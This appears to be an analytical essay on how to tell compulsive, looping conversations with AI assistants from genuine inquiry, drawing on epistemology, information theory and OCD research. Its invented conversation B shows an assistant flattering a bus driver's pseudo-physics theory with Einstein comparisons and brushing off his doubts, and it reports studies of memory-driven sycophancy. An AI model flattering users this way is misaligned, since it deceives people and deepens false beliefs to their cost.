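# When intellectual engagement with an AI becomes compulsive rather than truth-seeking

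## What the problem is, with three example conversations

People bring worries, theories and arguments to general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use such systems each month. Some conversations run to hundreds of messages. A long conversation can be an inquiry, in which a person gradually comes to understand a question better, or a loop, in which they keep returning to the same question without learning anything. A loop can also span several conversations. Some people in a loop are only wasting time, but others are acting on a compulsion, which means they feel driven to ask again because asking relieves distress or doubt, and they find it hard to stop. Inquiries and loops call for different responses from an assistant, but they can look much alike.

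### Three invented conversations

The three conversations that follow are inventions. A turn, here and later, is one message by either the person or the assistant.

In conversation A, an accountant lies awake with a twitch in one calf and asks an assistant whether a muscle twitch means ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles). The assistant answers that twitches are very common and usually harmless, that ALS also causes growing weakness, and that a doctor should look at any weakness. The accountant has none and feels better for about ten minutes, then starts asking again. Does it matter that the twitch is in the calf, that it has lasted nine days, or that it has now moved to the other leg? Can ALS start with twitching alone? What are the odds, as a number? Is the assistant sure? By two in the morning the accountant has asked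 in eleven different ways. The answer has hardly changed in substance, no weakness has appeared, and the accountant is about as frightened as at the start.

Conversation B begins with a good question. A bus driver who reads popular physics asks why nothing can travel faster than light and, after the explanation, wonders whether time might be a kind of friction in space. The assistant calls the idea original and writes an equation for it. The driver asks whether friction could explain gravity too, and the assistant writes another equation. Across 160 turns in nine days, the theory expands to cover dark matter, then consciousness, then the origin of the universe, while the assistant's praise goes from "an interesting angle" to comparisons with Einstein. The driver asks twice whether all this is nonsense, and both times the assistant replies that people doubted every great theory at first. Nobody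 has worked out a measurement that could prove the theory wrong, and the driver has begun writing to physics departments.

In conversation C, a nurse discusses free will with the assistant two or three evenings a week for five months, starting from the claim that if every act has earlier causes, nobody deserves blame for anything. In the first month the assistant explains compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even though it has causes, so long as it flows from the person's own reasons. The nurse describes a patient whose brain tumour changed what the patient wanted, and asks whether those weren't the patient's own reasons too. To answer, the assistant has to give a better account of what makes a reason someone's own. In the third month the nurse notices that the opening claim treated two questions as one, whether blame is ever fair and whether it is ever useful, and drops the part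 about usefulness after losing an argument over it. By the fifth month the nurse still leans towards the original view, but less confidently, and can state the best case against it.

All three people keep returning to one question, but what matters is whether they make epistemic progress, which is an improvement in their grasp of a question through new evidence, a credence that fits the evidence better, a sharper question or a better understanding. A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences are more informative than the number of turns, which would lead a program to flag the nurse first, but the size of a change in credence doesn't measure progress either. Suppose the accountant's credence in having ALS is 0.3 before the first question, falls to 0.05 after the answer, and is back at 0.3 within a quarter of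 an hour, and that this happens ten more times. The driver's credence in the friction theory rises from 0.1 to 0.95, and the nurse's credence that nobody deserves blame falls from 0.9 to 0.65. Judging by the size of the change alone would wrongly imply that the driver has learned the most.

The accountant made some progress at the first turn because the answer was good. About 70% of healthy people have benign twitches at some point, according to *A Case Report on a Young Male Taking Methylphenidate With Fasciculations*, and the most common causes include stress, caffeine and lack of sleep. *Characterization of Fasciculation Potentials (FPs) in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* explains that twitching indicates ALS only in combination with other findings, such as progressive weakness, wasting and signs of nerve damage in an electrical test of the muscles. The accountant later asked whether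 ALS can start with twitching alone, which also deserved a proper answer. Occasionally it has, and *Comparison of psychosocial factors between patients with benign fasciculations* mentions reports of such cases. So no truthful answer can bring the accountant's credence down to zero, which is what the accountant wants. A medical examination could lower it further, but asking the question in a twelfth wording can't.

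The driver's conversation is more deceptive because every reply adds new vocabulary and equations, but no evidence. The driver grew more confident because the assistant kept agreeing (researchers call this tendency sycophancy), and they never tested the theory in a way it could fail. The same nine days might have been a real inquiry if they had derived one number from the theory and compared it with a measurement. The nurse's claim was open to failure, and when part of it failed, the nurse changed position. That makes C clearly an inquiry, even though it has gone on longest and may never reach a settled answer.

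A conversation's purpose can also change partway through. In the sixth month, the nurse might start repeating old arguments late at night to quiet a private dread of being to blame for something. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year self-study of ChatGPT's role in coping with panic attacks, notes that a single exchange can move from explanation to reassurance to triage as the user adds information.

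Conversations like A and B do occur. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, people with relationship troubles asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "does he love me" over 15 to more than 200 exchanges. Most conversations in which people sought moral verdicts of this kind stayed level, as the accountant's does. Most conversations that risked distorting the user's picture of reality escalated, as the driver's does, though a severe risk of that sort appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes 19 real transcripts of the escalating kind. A delusional spiral is growing confidence in a false and often extraordinary belief over a long exchange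 with an assistant.

A person's sense that they are making progress is weak evidence of whether their engagement is compulsive or truth-seeking. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. One group compulsively asked open-ended questions, at the expense of their work and health, while trying to convince themselves that they were being productive. The group accounted for only 13 of 334 entries, so it shows that the pattern exists but is weak evidence of how common it is.

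### How an assistant produces its replies

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations. At each turn, the model takes the conversation so far as input and generates a reply. In the driver's case, that input includes every earlier compliment and equation, so by the ninth day the model is continuing a conversation that already presents the theory as a triumph.

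Until early 2025, each new conversation with a chatbot started from nothing. Then companies began to add what they call memory. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) explains that the application selects summaries of earlier conversations and places them beside the new message, while the underlying model stays the same. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other companies' assistants into its own, Gemini. With memory, the nurse needn't explain the tumour case again every evening, and the accountant's worry can carry over from one night to the next.

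Memory can also bias an assistant's judgment. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) compared six leading models with and without memory. Memories of conversations in which users had sought emotional support made the models more sycophantic when they later assessed arguments, poems and mathematical work. Memories of users describing harm from uncritical feedback made the models too critical. If the accountant and the nurse were the same person, remembering the bad night with the twitch could lead the assistant to judge an argument about free will less critically.

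Training also shapes the replies. Developers first train a model on a wide range of text and then adjust it, partly through human-feedback training. In a common version, people compare answers, a separate "preference model" learns to predict which ones they will favour, and developers tune the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Most such data record what people like when they judge an answer, which may differ from what serves them a month later. Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this in ordinary use, where conversations they had flagged as moderately or severely risky received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the average conversation. Developers now also train on other material, including examples generated from written descriptions of how an assistant should behave, but human feedback still plays a central part.

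### What sets an assistant apart from a friend or a search engine

A friend who got eleven calls in one night about the same twitch would stop answering or ask what was really going on. Members of an ALS forum responded similarly to an anxious poster in the thread *Hello Everyone*. "We've provided you information and reassurance," one member wrote, adding that the forum could not provide certainty. The same member pointed the poster to groups for health anxiety, advised against ChatGPT, and asked when the neurologist appointment was. As Gaertner points out, friends also forget things and check in, unlike a stored log of someone's past remarks.

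An AI assistant is available at two in the morning and answers the eleventh wording of a question as readily as the first, so other people's patience no longer limits how often someone can ask. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) analysed 100 Reddit posts about AI and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition of intrusive thoughts and compulsions that bring brief relief. One poster, who was now taking their questions to ChatGPT, guessed that friends believed the OCD had improved because the annoying questions had stopped.

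A traditional search engine is also available at two in the morning, but it returns pages written for a general audience, and after a few searches the accountant would have read the relevant ones. An assistant answers the exact question, including the calf, the nine days and the other leg, so each small change in wording produces an answer that looks new. Another of Barkhuff's posters wrote that Google also gives reassurance but doesn't go into the specifics as ChatGPT does. This difference is shrinking because search engines now include AI-written answers in their results, and some posters had come across reassurance there without looking for it.

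Assistants also rarely ask a clarifying question where a person would, and they will keep analysing a matter that nobody can resolve, such as whether a partner's intentions are good. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this continued analysis may encourage rumination (repetitive, passive thinking about one's distress), but they did not measure it. According to Stanford HAI, Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 transcripts, holds a similar view that the systems tend to extend conversations and have no way to slow one that is spiralling.

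But the nurse depends on these same properties. Few friends would argue about free will several evenings a week for five months, and search results can't answer an objection. A developer who limited how long assistants would discuss a question would help the accountant but hurt the nurse.

### Two errors

An assistant can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can feed a loop, by giving the accountant one more reassurance or the driver one more equation. It can also make a false interruption, which means interrupting a productive inquiry as if it were a loop. It would do this if it asked the nurse, in the third month, whether so much thinking about blame was healthy.

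Companies that build assistants recognise both dangers. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character that Anthropic intends for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend and never out of compulsion. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". They also call paternalism disrespectful and deny that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. OpenAI revised its public description of intended behaviour in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a move towards good judgment in cases that instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to loops, which warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

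These statements describe aims, and they leave much open about how to answer the eleventh wording of a question. In practice, responses look uneven. One of Barkhuff's posters reported that ChatGPT had suddenly stopped answering reassurance questions, and another reported that it had encouraged compulsions. Two posts can't show how often either happens.

The harm from each error depends on who is asking. If the assistant goes along with the driver, the driver may lose savings or a job. Interrupting the nurse is insulting and may end the most serious thinking the nurse has done in years. Shen and colleagues, who regard chatbot addiction as real, still caution against treating everyday behaviour as an illness. An interruption can be a mistake even when the person is in a loop. Suppose the accountant's twelfth message mentions, in passing, a foot that has started to drag. This is new evidence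 and a reason to see a doctor soon. An assistant that had stopped engaging with the subject would miss it.

Avoiding both errors depends on questions that psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have mostly studied separately. What counts as progress on a question that may have no final answer, such as free will? What distinguishes compulsive questioning from merely intense questioning? Why does reassurance wear off, and why can going over a problem with someone else make a person feel worse? How far can steady agreement shift a belief, and do long chats lead people astray as recommendation feeds are said to? Can anyone recognise a loop from the transcript alone? If an assistant recognises one, when may it interrupt an adult who wants to carry on, what should it say, and how could its developers train and test it to do so?

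## What counts as progress in an inquiry

Haziza's *Norms of Inquiry* defines an inquiry as the pursuit of an answer to a question. Inquiring requires an attitude such as curiosity and some action based on it, so someone who opens the fridge only to exercise an arm isn't inquiring into what is inside. Answers can be complete ("the keys are in the drawer") or partial ("they're in the drawer or the backpack"), so a person can make progress without fully answering the question.

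Epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge and belief, has mostly focused on whether a person has good enough evidence when they form a belief. Jane Friedman's *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020) covers the whole process of inquiry, from opening a question through investigating it to settling it. The rules for doing this well are norms of inquiry. A simple one, from Friedman's *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, is that anyone who wants to figure out a question ought to do what is necessary to figure it out.

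A person can easily learn things while breaking that rule. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, adapts an example of Friedman's in which Darius, a window washer, has to count the windows of a tower but keeps noticing other things, such as a child's light-up shoes and a blob of old gum. Darius forms several well-supported beliefs but loses count. So learning counts as progress only when it advances the question the person is asking. The bus driver in conversation B encountered many new terms in nine days, but none were relevant to whether time is a kind of friction.

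Falbo thinks that norms of inquiry are practical, like the rules for growing vegetables, and that the rationality of a belief is a separate matter. On that view, the main problem with asking the same thing over and over is that it wastes time. Friedman thinks there is more wrong with it than that.

### Checking a question that is already settled

Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone who turns off the stove, then goes back to look at the dial, feels the burner, and asks a neighbour to look too. Each check adds evidence, so it is hard to see what could be wrong with it apart from the time it takes. Friedman sets aside the compulsive checking found in OCD and argues that even an ordinary checker whose evidence keeps improving eventually makes an intellectual mistake. The argument has four premises:

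1. Checking whether the stove is off is a way of inquiring into whether it is off. (Touching the dial out of habit doesn't count.)
2. Anyone who inquires into a question suspends judgment about it, which means leaving it open for the time being. It would be odd to know who won an election and still be curious about who won.
3. Some evidence is too good for suspending judgment to be reasonable. A guest who has just left Joe on the sofa can't sensibly be agnostic about whether Joe is at the party.
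4. If the checker's evidence keeps improving, it will at some point become that good.

From that point on, every further check involves an unjustified attitude. A person can still listen to a neighbour who happens to ring with news of the stove, because the mistake lies in reopening the question. Double-checking is also allowed. Friedman holds that a person can know something on evidence that would still justify suspending judgment, and regards an occasional second look as a good way to maintain one's beliefs. The limit on double-checking is less clear, but Friedman tentatively suggests that people are near it when they know the answer and are fully aware that they know it.

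A related rule, the ignorance norm, says that one ought not to know the answer to a question and inquire into it at the same time. Haziza explains that this norm would account for why "I know it's raining, but I wonder whether it's raining" sounds incoherent. One can reconcile double-checking with the norm by saying that the checker stops believing the answer during the check and believes it again afterward.

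Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, finds this implausible and rejects the second premise, that inquiring involves suspending judgment. Riley, a student in an algebra exam, solves an equation, comes to know that x is 15, and then puts 15 back into the equation to make sure. If checking suspended Riley's knowledge, a well-prepared student with time to check would know less while checking than a classmate who had run out of time. Woodard thinks an inquirer only needs to be open to the possibility of error or improvement, and people can be open to this even about things they believe or know. A defender of the norm could reply that Riley is asking a different question, such as "do I know that x is 15?", but that confuses Riley's reason for checking with what Riley is checking, which is the value of x.

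Writing in *Inquiry*, Weatherson (2024) agrees with Friedman that to inquire is to have a questioning attitude and to believe is to treat a question as settled, but denies that taking both attitudes to one question is incoherent. This seems open to the objection that someone who already believes the stove is off could end the inquiry at once by reasoning "it's off, therefore it's off". Weatherson answers that inquirers often have good reason not to use everything they know. For example, Florian can't trust the kitchen scales' readings to find out whether the scales still work. Florian needs another set, even a worse one, because a check is meant to catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

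That purpose also explains when to stop checking. In an example that Weatherson takes from the philosopher Jessica Brown, a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased still reads the notes before operating, in case they have misremembered the morning's consultation. A seventeenth reading could only catch a mistake the surgeon had made in all sixteen earlier readings. Woodard also grants that further checking eventually becomes irrational. Since none of the three philosophers defends a seventeenth reading, the dispute is about what goes on in someone's mind during a reasonable second look.

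Friedman's main argument fits the accountant in conversation A rather badly, because it requires evidence that improves until it is overwhelming. The accountant's evidence stopped improving early and never ruled out ALS. Friedman also finds it worrying when a checker's epistemic position stays level, or rises and falls, but leaves those cases for another occasion. Weatherson's point about method applies more directly, since asking the same assistant a twelfth version of the question is much like using the scales to test their own accuracy. By then it may be unclear whether the accountant is inquiring at all. Woodard asks whether someone who checks mainly to relieve anxiety is genuinely checking, and is inclined to say that they can be.

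### Improvement with or without an answer

In *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, Falbo proposes a norm that forbids inquiring into a question when it is rational to be sure that doing so will bring no improvement. The norm doesn't mention knowledge, and Falbo counts many things as improvement, including a deeper understanding, a justified gain in confidence and the discovery of a mistake. In one example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell gave up smoking. Russell never did, so the question has no true answer, but Gertrude is better off for finding that out. Duff, a baker, breaks the norm by spending hours trying to work out the exact weight of the first loaf of bread while knowing that no record of it exists.

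Gertrude's case shows how a question can improve. The nurse in conversation C also improved a question, by separating whether blame is fair from whether it is useful. Neither question had an answer yet, but the nurse could now argue about one without slipping into the other.

An inquiry can also make progress by improving a person's credences, or degrees of confidence. In *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, Beddor (2024) argues that if people can know things without being absolutely certain of them, the goal of inquiry can't be knowledge and is instead to maximise the epistemic value of one's credences. One valuable property is calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims to which a person gives a credence of 0.7 are true, and likewise for other numbers. Nobody can judge calibration from a single belief, but a person can bring a single credence closer to what the evidence supports, which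 often means becoming less confident.

Gaining understanding is harder to spot from outside than reaching an answer. Weatherson discusses someone who accepts, on a trusted friend's word, that eating meat is wrong. They may know that it is wrong without knowing why, and to find out why, they would need much the same reasoning as someone still undecided. So a person who asks again about a settled matter may want the explanation, even if they seem to be asking for the answer.

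Some progress involves no new facts. In *Rules for the Inquiring Mind*, Rosa separates gathering information from armchair inquiry, which works on information the inquirer already has. Suppose someone wonders on 18 April whether the 15th was a public holiday, and remembers that there was one three days ago. They can answer the question by combining that memory with the date. Rosa explains the gain by distinguishing what information is about from how a person represents it. Deduction adds to the representation without changing what the information is about. Nearly all of the nurse's progress comes from armchair inquiry, so an assistant that counted only new facts would find almost no progress in five months of good conversation.

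### Measuring what a source adds

Where the question is whether a source is worth consulting again, information theory can put a number on it. For a yes-or-no question on which a person has credence p, the remaining uncertainty, in units called bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9, and zero at complete certainty.

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 that the answer to a question is yes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. They consult a source that is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. Their credence becomes 0.9 if the source says yes and 0.1 if it says no. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the source has supplied about 0.53 bits of information. Suppose the source says yes and the person asks again. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, right or wrong, the second yes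 was certain in advance and adds no information.

A second source, equally reliable but with independent errors, reduces the person's expected uncertainty by about 0.21 bits. The probability that it agrees with the first is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it agrees, the person's credence rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. If it disagrees, the two sources cancel out and the person's credence returns to 0.5, which leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.26 bits, compared with 0.47 before the second source.

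| Source consulted | Credence before | Credence after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| First source, repeating itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Second, independent source | 0.9 | 0.988 or 0.5 | 0.21 bits |
| Third, after the first two agree | 0.988 | 0.999 or 0.9 | 0.03 bits |

Asking an assistant a reworded question can add some information, since the reply can vary and a real discrepancy would be worth noticing. But the replies all come from the same model, so they are likely to share errors. For the accountant, a neurologist's examination is much closer to a second source than a twelfth reply would be.

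The small gain in the last row matters because checking takes time and effort. Friedman cites a result by the statistician I. J. Good that, on average, a person can't do worse by gathering more evidence before acting. But as Woodard points out, the result assumes that gathering evidence uses no time or other resources. An hour of lost sleep is a large sacrifice for 0.03 bits.

These figures are averages that someone calculates before consulting a source. A person who ends up more certain has not necessarily learned more. The driver's uncertainty fell from 0.47 bits to 0.29 as their credence in the theory went from 0.1 to 0.95, while the nurse's uncertainty rose from 0.47 to 0.93. The formula also assumes that people have already worked out every consequence of what they know, so it gives a mathematical proof a value of zero.

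### Why predictable drift is a warning sign

Whatever evidence a person is about to consult, the average of their possible later credences, weighted by their chances, equals their current credence. In the same example, the person has a credence of 0.9 before consulting the second source, with an 82% chance of it rising to 0.988 and an 18% chance of it falling to 0.5. The weighted average is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

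The proof takes one line. Let C be the claim and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the different things the person might learn next, exactly one of which will happen. A rational person who learns eᵢ moves to the credence P(C given eᵢ). The expected new credence is therefore

Σ P(eᵢ) × P(C given eᵢ) = Σ P(C and eᵢ) = P(C),

which is the present credence. The last step works because the eᵢ cover every possibility without overlapping. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In everyday terms, if I expect tomorrow's evidence to make me more confident on balance, I already have a reason to be more confident today. A rise can still be likelier than a fall, as it is here, but then the fall would have to be larger. What a rational person can't foresee is a net movement in one direction.

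By the third day, the driver could safely have predicted that the next message would bring more praise. Because the praise would have come whether the theory was true or false, it was no evidence for the theory. The driver's confidence in the theory should have stayed the same, but it rose each time.

The proof also limits how often a climb like the driver's should happen. Someone who rationally starts at 0.1 should give themselves at most a 10.5% chance of ever reaching 0.95. If that chance is q, those cases alone contribute 0.95q to the expected credence. The expected credence has to equal 0.1, so q can't exceed 0.1/0.95. The accountant drifts back to fear after each answer, with no new evidence and on a now-familiar schedule.

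A person's confidence in a theory can rise several times in a row without anything being wrong. Someone who investigates a true theory will usually grow more confident in it, and about one in ten of the ideas a well-calibrated person gives a credence of 0.1 will be true. The proof also assumes that the person forgets nothing and has allowed for everything they might learn, so it doesn't cover someone who thinks of a new argument. Repeated rises are still a reason to look back at the last few exchanges and ask whether any of them could have lowered the person's confidence.

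### Three hard cases

Falbo describes Piper, who has spent decades on why God permits evil, reading widely and arguing with believers and atheists late into the night. If there is no God, the question has no true answer. Falbo's norm still permits the inquiry, and rightly, since Piper can reasonably expect to understand the problem better. But the norm is so permissive that it would allow the inquiry to continue long after Piper had stopped getting anywhere. Whether Piper is making progress is a separate question, and answering it would require comparing Piper's thinking now with Piper's thinking ten years ago. Progress could include giving up an argument or answering an objection that used to seem unanswerable. If Piper's arguments and replies haven't changed in that time, the inquiry may have become a habit.

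A student re-reads a proof for the fifth time. The measure in bits doesn't help here, because every reading, including the first, scores zero. Rosa's account does better, because re-reading can reorganise what the student already knows. For example, the student may see for the first time why the third line needs the number to be prime. This is more likely if the student changes method, perhaps by rebuilding the proof from memory or dropping an assumption to see where the argument breaks. Re-reading the same lines in the hope that they will feel more convincing is closer to the surgeon's seventeenth look. A good test is whether the student can afterwards do something new, such as prove a slightly different theorem.

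Conversation C, the nurse's, looked like an easy case earlier, but the argument about drift makes it harder. The nurse's credence fell over five months of talking to an assistant that kept presenting the other side. If the nurse could have predicted each evening that they would end it a little less sure, this was drift too, only slower and more respectable than the driver's. I think two things count against that reading. Some evenings' discussions supported the nurse's view, as with the brain tumour example. And much of the progress doesn't depend on the credence. Even if it had ended where it began, the nurse would have gained a sharper question and a better grasp of the arguments.

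### A checklist of signs

No single sign is necessary, and one clear instance can make a stretch of conversation worthwhile. The accountant's later messages, up to the eleventh, show almost no signs of progress.

- The person has new evidence that bears on the question, such as a symptom, a measurement or a source that doesn't share the earlier one's errors.
- Their confidence has changed for a reason they can name, and would have gone the other way if that reason had turned out differently.
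- The question is better than it was. It may be narrower, or the person may have split it in two or dropped it because it rested on a mistake.
- They can explain why an answer holds, or apply it to a case that hasn't come up before.
- They have drawn a new conclusion from things they already knew, or found that two of those things conflict.
- They have withdrawn or corrected something they said earlier.
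- They can put the case against their own view in terms that an opponent would accept.
- When they checked an answer, they used a different method and guarded against a mistake that was still reasonably likely.
- They can say what would settle the matter, or why nothing available at present will.

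## What makes questioning compulsive rather than intense

The signs of progress help show whether an inquiry is getting anywhere, but not whether the person could stop. Someone may ask an assistant pointless questions all afternoon and still put the phone down as soon as dinner is ready. Clinicians define compulsion more narrowly. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes compulsions as repeated acts, such as checking or washing, or mental acts, such as silent counting, that a person feels driven to perform in response to an obsession (an intrusive, unwanted thought) or according to rigid rules. The acts are meant to reduce distress or prevent a dreaded event, but they are clearly excessive or have no realistic connection to what they are meant to prevent. A person can ask questions compulsively without having OCD, because a diagnosis also requires that the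 obsessions or compulsions take up a lot of time, for example more than an hour a day, or cause serious distress or impairment.

### How relief strengthens the urge to ask

The accountant in conversation A goes through the same four steps each time:

1. The calf twitches, the accountant thinks of ALS, and anxiety rises.
2. The accountant asks the assistant about it.
3. A calming answer arrives within seconds, and the anxiety falls.
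4. Because relief followed the question, the accountant feels a stronger urge to ask when the next twitch comes.

Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an act removes something unpleasant, which makes the person more likely to repeat it. In positive reinforcement, the act brings something pleasant, such as another compliment for the bus driver in conversation B. Neither process depends on whether the answer is true. The relief also comes at once, while the bad day at work after four hours' sleep comes much later. Because the accountant always asks, they never find out whether the fear would have faded without an answer.

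*The Epistemic and Zetetic Irrationality of Incessant Checking in OCD*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the same process in an imagined woman, Stella. She fears she caught HIV four months ago, although she used a condom. She has taken nine tests, all negative. Each one calms her for a few days at most, and from each she learns that the only way to cope with the worry is to test again.

### What repeated checking does to memory

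*OCD-like checking in the lab* (van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues, 2017) reports that around 80% of people with OCD check things repeatedly, and that they usually say they do it to feel more certain. *Repeated checking causes memory distrust* (van den Hout and Kindt, 2003) tested whether checking makes people less certain.

In their experiment, healthy volunteers used a computer animation of a gas stove with six rings. They turned three rings on, turned them off, and checked that they were off. They then reported which three rings they had just checked, and rated how confident they were in that memory and how vivid and detailed it was. Half of them then repeated the routine about twenty times with varying sets of rings, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Finally, everyone did one more round on the stove and answered the same questions about it.

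In two experiments, with 39 and 40 people, the stove group remembered the last round about as accurately as the first, but their memories had become much less vivid and detailed, and people trusted them less. The light-bulb group showed no such change. The first memory test might have warned the light-bulb group to pay more attention at the end, so van den Hout and Kindt ran a third experiment without that test, on two groups of 20, and got the same result. They think that as a task becomes familiar, people take in its general meaning and notice less of what it looks like, which leaves a memory they distrust because it is faint.

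Van den Hout and colleagues later pooled 28 experiments of this kind. Repeated checking lowered confidence by 0.89 standard deviations (Hedges's g), vividness by 0.90 and detail by 0.87. If the changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.89 means that the average person who kept checking the stove lost more confidence than about 81% of the comparison group. Accuracy fell much less, by 0.34, but the original finding that checking leaves it untouched still needs correcting. Only 3 of the 17 experiments with usable accuracy figures had detected this drop, because most were too small to pick up a modest effect.

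Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006), in *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, found the same effect in 50 students using a real stove or sink, so it doesn't depend on the animation. It may not depend on checking either, since *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013) reports memory distrust in people who had only used the same object repeatedly. This fits the familiarity explanation. In a new experiment with 88 students, van den Hout and colleagues also timed each round and found that people sped up quickly over the first ten or so, as they would if the checking were becoming automatic.

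This is a second reason why compulsive checking continues. The checker gets some relief, but also remembers the last check less clearly, and so has a new reason to doubt it. It is uncertain whether the same happens with questions to an assistant. The pooled experiments included only 93 people with OCD and tested memory for handling objects, whereas the accountant can scroll up and reread the last answer. The closest parallel is probably re-reading, which van den Hout and colleagues say people with OCD also do when they distrust an automatic skill, in this case their understanding of a text.

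### Whether incessant checking is irrational

Stella's testing is irrational in a practical sense, because she cancels plans and misses deadlines for a few days' calm. The conference paper examines whether she is also irrational as an inquirer. It uses the success norm, a version of which the philosopher Hubacher Haerle has defended. Under this norm, a person ought not to inquire into a question if the only reasonable view is that the inquiry will not achieve its aim.

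Stella could break this rule in two ways. She might wrongly believe that a tenth test will give her the certainty that nine did not, which is an epistemic mistake because it lies in what she believes. Or she might know that a tenth test won't settle anything and book it anyway. Her belief is then correct, and the fault is zetetic, meaning that it lies in how she conducts the inquiry. The paper presents this as an improvement on accounts that locate the irrationality in only one place. It says that Friedman locates it in belief and Hubacher Haerle in inquiry.

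More testing can't resolve Stella's fears. If each test independently had a 1% chance of missing an infection, the chance of nine misses in a row would be one in a billion billion, so ordinary laboratory error is no longer a serious possibility. But she also worries that the virus is still hiding or that someone is sabotaging the tests. Either would spoil every test, so a tenth negative result wouldn't address either fear.

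The distinction matters in practice because an explanation might correct a false belief about what another test can do, but is unlikely to help someone who already agrees with it. Clinicians routinely ask people with OCD whether they think their fears are true, but the paper points out that standard assessments don't capture whether people correctly judge how likely their checking is to help. Many people probably don't fit either description for long. The accountant may see at lunchtime that a twelfth answer would be useless, then believe at two in the morning that it might help. It is also debatable whether "irrational" is the right word for someone who knows they should stop and finds they can't. A rule about what people ought to do assumes they have some control over it, and a compulsion reduces that control without always removing it.

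### Long hours, passion and curiosity

Time spent is a poor guide to compulsion, as the nurse in conversation C shows. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (2026) cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in activities such as gaming or shopping was often temporary. What people use an assistant for may matter more than how long they use it. Shen and colleagues mention a study in which people who used chatbots mainly to look things up reported greater well-being than other users, though looking things up may not have been the cause.

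The psychologist Robert Vallerand defines a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, finds important and puts time and energy into, and he distinguishes two kinds. People with a harmonious passion have freely made the activity part of who they are, and it leaves room for the rest of their lives. People with an obsessive passion feel an internal pressure to do it, often because their self-esteem or other people's acceptance has come to depend on it. If the assistant went offline for a week, a nurse with a harmonious passion would be disappointed and perhaps read a book about free will. A nurse with an obsessive passion would be restless and irritable, and might miss a friend's birthday to use the assistant when it came back. Obsessive passion is close to compulsion because the nurse feels driven and finds it hard to stop, but the nurse still loves the subject,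 whereas the accountant would be glad never to think about ALS again.

Curiosity can be hard to tell from compulsion because it can be unpleasant too. The economist George Loewenstein described it as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's knowledge, and the psychologist Jordan Litman distinguishes this kind from curiosity that is enjoyable. Someone who can't remember an actor's name may be bothered by it until they look it up. Looking it up relieves the bad feeling, so this is negative reinforcement too. But once they have the name they stop caring, whereas the accountant gets a good answer within a minute and is asking again ten minutes later. The accountant also has use for only one answer, while a curious person is usually willing to hear whichever is true.

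### The dispute over chatbot addiction

People often describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction. Addiction and compulsion overlap, but they typically begin differently. A gambler starts because gambling is exciting, and may later gamble mainly to escape feeling bad. Someone with OCD acts out of dread from the start and may never enjoy the act. The driver, who gets a thrill from each new equation, would be a more likely candidate for addiction than the accountant.

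The strongest case that chatbot addiction exists comes from Shen and colleagues' study of Reddit posts. They compared the symptoms people described with psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts and behaviour, 32% conflict with the rest of life, 23% failed attempts to cut down, 19% withdrawal (feeling bad when unable to use the chatbot) and 14% use that changed the person's mood. Their list of symptoms doesn't include the sixth component, tolerance (needing more and more for the same effect). One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats and still couldn't stop. Shen and colleagues argue that leaving real problems like this undiagnosed harms people. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also propose treating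 intensive chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework.

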